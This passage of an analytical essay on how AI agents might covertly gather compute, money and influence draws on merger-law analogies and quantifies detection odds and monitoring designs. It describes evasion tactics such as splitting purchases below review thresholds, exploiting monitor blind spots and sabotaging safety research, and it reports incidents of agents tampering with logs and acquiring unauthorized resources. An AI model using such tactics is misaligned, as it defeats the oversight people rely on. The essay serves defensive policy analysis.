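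AI systems may also have exempt zones in practice. A company that checks only cloud bills above $1,000 has created one, even if its rules require permission for smaller ones. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to "skirt precisely below static thresholds", for instance by slowing their transactions to avoid an automatic halt. This is a forecast by Google DeepMind researchers, not a test result. But firms needed only a reason and knowledge of the reporting threshold to price mergers just below it, despite heavy penalties.

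Some gains would not appear in any count of resources. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that AI systems doing AI research could make very fast progress through better software, without the new chips that have so far alerted outsiders. If better code let the same chips do three times as much work, a register of compute would show no change.

Arbel and colleagues think that denying AI systems any lawful way to hold property could backfire, because an agent whose goals differ from its developers' would still want resources and would get them in less visible ways. They propose companies that humans own and AI systems run. Every contract or payment would require a digital certificate, so that courts could see the companies' assets and confiscate them. They acknowledge the worry that a patient, deceptive system could use such a company to collect assets it might otherwise struggle to get.

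The proposal resembles premerger notification and has a similar weakness, because an agent could run a small, honest company and do everything else outside it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses to check an agent's certificate before dealing with the agent.

### Two hundred small steps

Suppose an agent buys compute without permission, and the provider reviews only purchases above $1,000. The agent could spend $180,000 without review by making 200 purchases of $900 each, and the provider wouldn't review any of them if it made 2,000. Merger thresholds work the same way for a chain that buys clinics one at a time from different owners.

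Now suppose there is no line, and each purchase has an independent 1% chance of discovery. The chance that all *n* purchases escape is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that somebody discovers at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 200 purchases, that is about 87%.

| Number of steps | Chance of discovery if all are below a fixed line | With a 1% chance per step | With a 0.1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
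| 50 | 0% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 0% | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The agent might try to reduce its risk by taking smaller steps. If a step half as large is half as likely to attract attention, this doesn't help, because the agent needs twice as many steps, and 400 steps at 0.5% each still carry a total risk of about 87%. If a step half as large is only a quarter as likely to attract attention, the total risk falls to 63%. Splitting a large gain into small ones therefore helps only if halving a gain more than halves its chance of being noticed. The extreme case is a fixed threshold below which nobody checks.

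The 87% figure also depends on the chances of discovery at each step being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. An agent that finds a trick that works is likely to use it again, and so are its copies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitoring covers this trick at all, and that if it does, each use has a 10% chance of discovery. Each step still carries a 1% risk, but the risk over 200 steps is only 10%, because repeated use would almost certainly be discovered, but only if the monitoring covers the trick.

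Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem in their proposal for several layers of defence, which depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. If each of three layers misses one attempt in ten, together they miss one in a thousand when they fail independently, but one in ten when they always fail together.

Discovering one step might not reveal the rest. If each step had a 1% chance of being discovered, an agent that took 200 steps would on average keep the gains from 198 of them. OpenAI's staff wiped out the agents' first message board in July 2026 without knowing it existed, and the agents soon built another. But repetition can also help investigators, because once they know about a trick, they can search old records for other uses of it.

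People may also discover a step and do nothing effective about it. If only one discovery in ten leads anyone to stop the agent, a 1% chance of discovery at each step means a 0.1% chance of being stopped. Over 200 steps, the agent's chance of being stopped is then 18%, compared with 87% if every discovery led to a stop.

Finding no build-up of resources can be weak or fairly strong evidence against one, depending on these assumptions about monitoring. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a build-up is under way. If there was an 87% chance that people would have discovered it, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 1.5%. If a shared blind spot cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. If every step could stay below a fixed detection threshold, it should remain at 10%.

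### From a local monopoly to decisive power

The merger studies document local monopolies and protected incumbents, but none shows a firm coming to dominate a whole economy through small purchases. A chain with hundreds of dialysis clinics could worsen its patients' care, but it had no power to stop the FTC from suing it. Its gains often didn't reinforce each other, since owning a clinic in one town gave it no extra hold over patients in another town hundreds of miles away.

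Grace uses the comparison with firms to argue against alarm about AI. She restates the usual case for an AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations can do things far beyond any individual, and they pursue goals that differ from human welfare. By the same reasoning they should end up controlling the future, yet people don't generally regard them as a threat to human existence. She concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations".

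*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a forum post written in reply, objects that corporations are the wrong comparison because the US and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. It argues that the greatest danger should come from the most powerful organisations. This is a fair point about how much power an organisation can hold, but it is less relevant to covert accumulation, because governments hold their armies and tax powers openly.

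Grace anticipates a better reply, that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI would then have to mention these limits and show that they don't apply to AI. Tomašev and colleagues, who also compare groups of agents to corporations, give some reasons why they might not. Agents can exchange information very quickly, copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims, and a single coordinator can deal with all of them without layers of managers.

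These advantages would let a group of agents work together on a larger scale than a firm can, but they don't show that a group would do so for its own ends. Even in the Hugging Face breach, some agents left the message board instead of joining in.

If a system makes 200 small gains, each worth 1% of its original resources, it ends up with three times what it started with. If it can reinvest, so that each gain is 1% of what it has by then, it ends up with about seven times what it started with. Neither increase is decisive if others grow equally fast. Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats, and doubts that greater intelligence must eventually win over money, allies and other advantages.

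An AI system that controlled a bottleneck might not need a large share of anything. Two clinics out of thousands can make a monopoly when patients have nowhere else to go. Similarly, administrator access to a developer's data centres would be a small holding, but it would give a system control over everything running there. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a system gains this access and eventually takes covert control of the company. The merger evidence makes it plausible that control of a bottleneck can go unopposed, but it has no bearing on whether a system could go from controlling one company to controlling an economy.

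Rivals might also oppose it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a mix of open-source, public and private AI development to check AI power, much as competition checks large firms. Arbel and colleagues expect AI-run companies that profit from trade to have a reason to thwart any such company that threatens the legal order.

The merger studies suggest some caution about relying on rivals to object, since a firm can gain when its competitors merge and prices rise across the industry. Similarly, an AI system that loses compute to another has a reason to object, but it may not do so if it would also benefit from weaker oversight.

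### The counterpart of a killer acquisition

The AI counterpart of a killer acquisition would be a system weakening a rival or an overseer before either became a threat. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that a system could sabotage safety research that might expose its flaws or those of its successors, or subtly alter the monitoring meant to detect it.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists deleting successor models among the things AI systems can already do. A successor model is probably the closest match to a competing drug, since its success would make the existing product obsolete.

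Sabotage would not add to the system's compute or money. Monitoring based only on growth in resources would therefore miss it, just as the HHI doesn't change when a firm buys a rival that has no sales yet.

An AI system could also undermine threatening research more easily than a drug company can through a killer acquisition. The company has to find the project and buy it, but an AI system that does research for its developer may be given the job of improving its own oversight. If the system has something to protect from that oversight, it has a reason to do the job badly.

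Most research fails, so sabotage would be hard to recognise. Suppose that 80% of safety projects fail without sabotage and 90% fail with it. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion of sabotage should raise it only to about 11% after one failure. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma faced the same difficulty with drugs, so they compared overlapping projects with others. An equivalent test for AI would compare a system's results on research that might constrain it with its results on equally difficult research that wouldn't.

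Overseers of AI have an advantage over merger regulators because another team can repeat sabotaged research and get a different answer, whereas a company that buys a drug's patent can stop anyone else from developing the drug. Repeating the research is a much weaker protection if all the teams rely on copies of the same model.

None of the 2026 incidents is a clear example of such sabotage. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, but they were trying to fool a scoring program, which is very different from disabling a future overseer.

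### Whether hiding limits growth

Covert accumulation might limit itself, because the need to hide slows growth. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online forum post, describes a system that has escaped its developer and has to hide, improve itself and gather resources. A large training run would make the system more capable but easier to notice, and gathering resources would both expose it and distract it from improving itself. It could alternate between these tasks, but that would take time, and AI projects with open access to compute would pull ahead.

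A commenter replied that companies can easily keep large training runs secret, since outsiders know no details of those at SSI or Thinking Machines, two AI start-ups. Another commenter answered that the firms supplying the data centres presumably know who their customers are. Both can be true, because a supplier needs a customer to bill even when the public knows nothing about the training run. An escaped AI system would need a false identity that passed the supplier's checks, or a person willing to act for it. A system still inside its developer could use the machines it already runs on.

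A system could also wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system that doesn't age might prefer a restrained, covert approach. But a system that waits can fall behind if others are improving. If a hidden system doubles its capability every two years while its rivals start level and double theirs every year, it will have an eighth of their capability after six years. Waiting also gives people more time to find old evidence of the system. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone re-examines the records and discovers it, the chance of discovery over 20 years is 64%.

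The dialysis chains had less of this problem because they hardly needed to hide. Patients and staff could see who owned a clinic, but nobody responsible for objecting was checking the purchases. An AI system whose growth looked like useful work could avoid the conflict in much the same way, because it would only have to hide its purpose. The forum post suggests that an escaped system's main competitor would be one that pretended to share its developer's aims and allied with the owner of a large AI company.

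### Speed and reversal

US merger law gives officials 30 days for an initial review. An agent taking 200 steps would need nearly four years at one step a week, or three hours and twenty minutes at one step a minute.

The OpenAI model that contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026 kept running for more than two and a half hours after the alert, long enough for at least 150 more steps at one step a minute. A high chance of discovery is therefore not much use if the response is slow. But speed can also expose an agent, as when a burst of firewall alerts revealed the mining on the servers of ROME's developers.

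Reversing an AI system's gains should usually be easier than undoing a merger. A developer can cancel a password in seconds, whereas El Paso kept its illegal purchase for some 17 years after the government sued. This advantage shrinks as people depend more on the system, and it disappears if copies of the system are running on machines the developer doesn't control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which millions of copies work throughout a company and its partners, and a developer in that position would have to disrupt its own business to remove them.

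### How visible the gains would have to be

The answer depends on how many steps a system needs to take before people can no longer stop it. Call that number *N*, and let *q* be the chance that people discover any one step and end the build-up as a result. If the chances are independent, the system succeeds with a probability of

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

Suppose people want to keep that probability down to 1%, an arbitrary target. They then need a *q* of about 21% if 20 steps are enough, 2.3% if it takes 200, and 0.23% if it takes 2,000. A build-up through many steps gives people many chances to notice, so they can meet the target even if each step is fairly inconspicuous. They need to watch much more closely if a few steps would be enough.

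The table takes 200 steps as the number needed and keeps the same 1% target.

| Assumption | What people would have to notice |
|---|---|
| They check only steps above a fixed size | The running total, since every step can stay below the line |
| Chances are independent, and any discovery ends the build-up | About 2.3% of steps |
| Chances are independent, but only one discovery in ten ends the build-up | About 23% of steps |
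| One blind spot could hide every step | The blind spot itself, unless its probability is already below 1% |
| Each discovery removes only one gain | Almost every step, since catching half of them only means that the system needs about 400 attempts |
| People can see the gains and approve of them | What the system is using them for |

These figures are for a single system. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, unless people learned enough from catching the others to stop it.

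In practice people may wait for clearer signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unauthorised resource acquisition as one of seven indicators that people are losing control of AI, and grade the danger from level 0 to level 5. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. They expect loss of control to develop gradually, which would leave time to respond at the lower levels. But the levels are based on what people have observed, so a system that hid its gains well could be rated level 0 until it no longer needed to hide them.

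## Monitoring the compute, money and influence that AI systems hold

An AI system that gathered resources covertly would probably leave records with organisations that collect them for other purposes. Cloud companies measure usage to bill customers, banks watch for money laundering, and governments publish contracts to discourage corruption. Most of these records name a person or company but do not show whether software was acting for them. Many reporting duties also apply only above a certain size.

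### Compute

Cloud companies know how much computing each customer uses because they charge for it, but they may know much less about who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required them to check the identity of foreign customers and report foreign transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

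Even if adopted, the rule would miss most of what an AI agent might do. An agent using an American company's account would look like a domestic customer, and an agent can run for years without training anything.

The rule also seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal rested on a 2021 order about cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which weakened the legal basis for the training reports.

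Some laws require developers to report large training runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws add up the operations used across the stages of training, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing one long run into two.

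A single running agent uses far less computing than the California threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. In it, one expert says that running a leading model takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen would do about 2 × 10²³ in a year. That is one five-hundredth of the threshold, and none of it would count as training. Under these laws, an authority can learn how much computing went into a model, but not what the model has gathered since.

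A register of chips would bring governments closer to knowing how much compute AI systems hold. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the measures governments would need to stop dangerous AI development and grade how ready each one is. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres, but give their lowest grade to secure location tracking built into chips. These estimates are preliminary and cover only the technology, not whether governments would agree to use it.

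Congress has considered requiring location checks on exported chips, mainly to keep them out of China. A committee approved the House bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By mid-July the bill had not yet become law, but it was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report from Senator Banks's office.

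The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site inventories, a US company's certificate that all its chips were accounted for, or a "ping" test, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A later draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) kept the location check and added a duty for export licence holders to notify the Commerce Department.

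With a fuller register, an authority could compare the number of chips made with the number located, much as economists found hidden mergers by subtracting known deals from total spending. Suppose manufacturers have sold a million chips, inspectors have found 960,000, and owners have scrapped 25,000. That leaves 15,000 missing, enough for a large secret data centre. But a 1% counting error would be 10,000 chips, so counting errors might explain most of the gap.

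The comparison would also miss an agent that used idle time on chips in known locations, such as the chips that mined cryptocurrency on the servers of ROME's developers. To detect this, the owner has to compare what the chips did with the approved jobs.

### Money

An AI agent needs little money to keep running. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one would cost about $75 a day at current prices, so $10,000 would run it for more than four months.

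The best-known reporting threshold in American banking is also $10,000. Banks must report cash transactions above that amount to the Treasury, and must add together the transactions they know a customer made on the same day. Splitting a payment to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. The HSR Act has a similar ban for mergers.

The cash report and the structuring offence would do little to constrain an AI agent. The report covers notes and coins, which an agent can't hand over a counter. The offence applies only to a person who intends to avoid the report. If an agent split payments on its own initiative, its user might not have intended to avoid the report, and a court can't convict the agent.

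Banks rely more on judgement for electronic payments. They must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime, and may report smaller ones. They must also record the details of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass those details to the next bank. A software company that pays a cloud provider $75 a day is unlikely to arouse suspicion, whether a person or an AI system decided to make the payments.

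If the account belongs to a company, an investigator would want to know who owns it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to name anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign ones registered to do business there. Britain has a public register of people who own or control more than 25% of a company, and began requiring them to verify their identities in November 2025. The EU's top court ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still consult them.

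Owners can get below a percentage threshold by splitting their shares. If five partners own 20% each, none reaches 25%, although a separate test of control might still identify one of them. Even a correct entry may reveal little about an AI system's role. If a woman owns a company and lets an AI system make all its decisions, the register will show her name. A court would then have somebody to hold responsible, but it couldn't tell from the register that the system is in charge.

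An AI system's money normally has to be in someone else's account. Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because any person or program with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. Outsiders can usually see the payments on a public ledger, but not who or what has the key.

Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers. Since December 2024, crypto companies in the EU have also had to send identifying details with every transfer, however small. Splitting a payment into smaller ones therefore doesn't avoid the rule, but the rule doesn't cover payments from one private wallet to another. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an escaped agent that earns cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws for rewards, then spends it on computing. One of their interviewees warned that analysts can easily overestimate what a public ledger reveals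 about a particular agent.

### Influence

Influence has no natural unit, whereas money can be counted in dollars and compute in hours of chip time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list recruiting people to help as one way an AI system might acquire resources without permission, but nobody keeps a register of such help. The available records cover only a few formal ways of influencing decisions.

A US lobbying firm does not have to register a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter. A client that paid ten firms $3,000 each could therefore spend $30,000 a quarter without appearing on the register. US lobbying law also defines a lobbyist as an individual, so an AI system that wrote to hundreds of legislators for its user would probably not count as one.

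Government purchasing records may be more useful. Bollinger and colleagues describe a defence ministry that lets an AI system manage its supplies. The system starts making purchases its commanders did not intend, gives explanations that satisfy them, and becomes hard to replace. Outsiders might notice more orders going to fewer suppliers, or repeated contract changes that widened the system's role. Decades of records from before the system arrived would show what was normal.

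The HHI could measure changes in how concentrated purchases are among suppliers. If a ministry buys equally from ten suppliers, the index is 1,000. If the system then gives half of all orders to one of them and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the index rises to about 2,800. The favoured supplier might be cheaper, so the rise would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove wrongdoing. The calculation could also miss small orders, because US agencies don't have to publish most purchases below $15,000 individually.

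Social media companies can see when a network of accounts shares devices or internet addresses, while outsiders mostly see the posts. Constant activity is one clue that an AI runs an account. Bollinger and colleagues mention an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but later agents could easily limit their activity to working hours. Observers can also mistake people for AI agents. Many accounts on a social network meant only for AI agents turned out to be run or directed by people.

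Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a unique cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would be tied to the same owner. An authority could then add up everything one owner's agents hold, even if they use different accounts.

The proposed controlled market would admit only agents with such an identity. The open internet has no such entry requirement, so an agent without an identity could pose as a person there, and websites could prevent that only by making people prove they are human. One of Bollinger's interviewees thought that trying to tell agents and humans apart would soon be futile, and recommended applying the same security checks to both.

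### Looking for traces from outside

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 traces that an AI system might leave, and grade each on how easily people could monitor it and how useful it would be. They draw on 14 interviews with experts in computer security, AI and open-source investigation (research using public information). They had 12 weeks for the project and call the result preliminary.

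| Trace | Ease of monitoring | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Far more work or skill than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
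| Purchasing, budgets and filings that depart from an institution's plans | High | Medium |
| Activity and leaked passwords in public code | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weak security at suppliers of AI products | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity without breaks, or faster than a person could manage | Medium | Low |

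None of the 12 is mainly about payments. The paper discusses unusual bills and cryptocurrency wallets elsewhere, but says financial traces need a separate research project.

Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to look, a judgement that comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director. Few organisations have enough chips to run the best models for many users, so an agent that depends on such a model has to keep sending requests to one of these companies.

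His reasoning is sound but incomplete, because millions of ordinary programs send requests to the same companies. An agent would stand out only if the volume or timing of its requests was unusual. Another interviewee, a security engineer, described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. The summary also claims that outsiders can monitor this traffic without special access, which seems inconsistent with the medium grade in the table and with a later passage that describes such signals as beyond ordinary open-source methods.

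Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework on a real loss of control, because they knew of no confirmed case. Their paper came out on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and researchers can now use that incident for a rough first test.

Traffic to an outside AI provider would probably not have revealed that attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI, which has its own models. Unexpected outside connections are a better warning sign in both this case and the ROME case, but the paper rates them as hard to monitor without regulatory access. In both incidents, the people responsible for the machines noticed the problem. Based on only these two incidents, requiring such people to report what they find looks more promising than asking outsiders to watch.

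Published conversations are much easier to collect. Bollinger and colleagues cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that searched more than 183,000 of them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of incidents per month rose almost fivefold. Part of the rise could be because more people used agents or posted about the odd things agents did. The incidents mostly concern deception and disobedience, so they are better evidence of how AI systems behave than of what resources those systems hold.

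### Checks that an agent can't predict

Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring with changing, undisclosed triggers to catch agents that stay just below fixed thresholds, and they compare this to a financial audit. Banks similarly keep secret many of the signs they treat as suspicious, and US law forbids them to tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious.

Random checks can achieve much the same thing without a secret rule. Auditors sometimes select payments at random, giving larger ones a proportionally larger chance. Suppose a provider checks one purchase, on average, for every *A* dollars its customers spend. A purchase of *s* dollars then has a chance of *s*/*A* of being selected. An agent that spends *T* dollars in equal purchases makes *T*/*s* of them, so the expected number of checks is

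(*T*/*s*) × (*s*/*A*) = *T*/*A*

The size of the purchases cancels out, so splitting them gains the agent nothing. If each purchase is small compared with *A*, the chance of at least one check is about

1 − e^(−*T*/*A*)

The agent in the earlier example spends $180,000 in purchases of $900 to stay below a $1,000 review line. If the provider instead makes one random check per $60,000 spent, on average, it can expect to check three of the agent's purchases and has a 95% chance of checking at least one. That chance stays the same if the agent makes purchases of $90 or knows exactly how the system works.

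If the agent divides its spending equally among ten providers and each makes one check per $60,000, the expected total is still three checks, even though the providers share no data. However, a provider that found an unauthorised purchase would see only its own part of the build-up, so somebody would still have to ask the others.

Reviewers may also check an unauthorised purchase without recognising it as one. If they recognise only half of those they check, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. A provider with $6 billion of small purchases a year would have to make 100,000 checks. With fewer checks, an agent could spend more before anyone was likely to look.

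Undisclosed triggers also raise a legal problem because, as in the Illumina case, firms need to know in advance whether a reporting rule applies to them. A government could address this by publishing its reporting rules and keeping only its choice of inspections unpredictable, as tax authorities do.

Whoever runs the monitoring could also become a target. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, might take over a central overseer and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. Bollinger and colleagues think there is too much data to monitor without AI, so some AI systems would probably need to know the triggers. A random draw is safer than a secret rule here because learning how it works doesn't help an agent avoid it, although an agent that could change the draw would still defeat it.

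### Applying the merger lessons

Parts of existing law already resemble the fixes that competition authorities have tried or economists have used for unreported mergers.

| Design | Compute | Money | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up holdings by controller | The EU and California add up a model's training, but not what its copies use later | US banks add up a customer's cash for one day, at that bank only | Each US lobbying firm counts only its own fees |
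| Require notice beforehand | EU developers must notify once they know a model will pass the threshold | US banking rules require no notice before an AI system gets control of an account | US lobbyists can register up to 45 days after being hired |
| Keep a power to examine small cases | The European Commission can apply its stricter rules to models below the threshold | US banks may report suspicious payments of any size | The US lobbying register has no close equivalent |
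| Compare totals with declared items | Chips made against chips located | An agent's spending against its approved budget | An agency's total spending against its published contracts |

The largest gap is in totalling holdings by who controls them, because somebody has to decide which holdings belong to an AI system, and there is no agreed test for that. Suppose a delivery company lets an agent manage $5 million of stock and gives it a card with a $2,000 limit, and the agent has also opened two cloud accounts that nobody approved. The agent legally owns nothing, but if an authority counted everything the agent can direct, it would record more than $5 million, and thousands of ordinary business systems would look alarming.

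A more useful test might count everything an agent can use without asking a person, except what somebody knowingly gave it. In the example, only the two cloud accounts would count. The company could run this test itself by comparing its bills with its list of approvals, and a public rule could require it to report large differences.

That test would miss a system that gradually became impossible to replace, like the one in the imagined defence ministry, if people had approved each of its powers. Requiring notice beforehand would suit this case better. A regulator might ask for notice whenever staff would need more than, say, a day to take back a function from an AI system. A hospital would then report a system that controlled all its drug orders, but not one that drafted its letters. The threshold should probably not be a sum of money, which worked badly for dialysis clinics.

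An authority would need tips to use a call-in power over smaller cases. Barnett and colleagues list protected channels for whistleblowers among the measures that face no technical obstacle. An employee who sees that a system has more access than anyone approved could alert the authority long before the system's holdings reached a reporting threshold.

### Objections to closer monitoring

The most serious objection is privacy. An authority that combined cloud bills, bank records and social media accounts to find a few AI systems would also learn a lot about everyone else. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that ping tests can check a chip's location without government surveillance. This is a reasonable answer for chips, because the test need only measure how long a reply takes, but it doesn't address the privacy of payments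 or messages. Random checks by each company would intrude less than a central database, because the records would stay with the company unless a check found something.

False alarms could also overwhelm the people responding to them. Suppose an AI system is misusing 100 of a cloud company's million accounts. A detection method that flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

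Enforcement against structuring, the splitting of deposits to avoid a report, shows how much harm a hasty response can do. US tax investigators used to seize money from small businesses whose cash deposits stayed below $10,000. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten. Some of the owners may still have structured their deposits, but others had ordinary reasons for depositing small amounts. Congress later restricted such seizures.

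A company could respond to a first alarm by asking the account holder to confirm the payment instead of freezing the account. It would need to reach her through a channel the agent didn't control, because an agent that can read her email could answer for her.

Reporting also costs money. American financial institutions filed about 21 million reports of cash transactions in fiscal year 2023. Wollmann could compare the cost of reporting dialysis mergers with the value of the lives that reporting would save, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from AI systems accumulating resources. It would therefore make sense to start with records that companies already keep and add new reports only where those records are inadequate.

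Finally, an agent might run on a local machine, using a model that anyone can download. It would have no account with an AI provider, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that outsiders would see almost nothing. One of their interviewees was not very worried, because models running on hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". But downloadable models keep improving, and an agent that broke into a server with sixteen good chips could run a much better one.

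A local agent would still have to deal with people to gain money or influence. It might buy something, apply for a job or ask a stranger for help, and the person it dealt with could report it. Bollinger and colleagues note that such a report may be the only visible sign that anything has happened. Several public databases accept reports of AI incidents, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.
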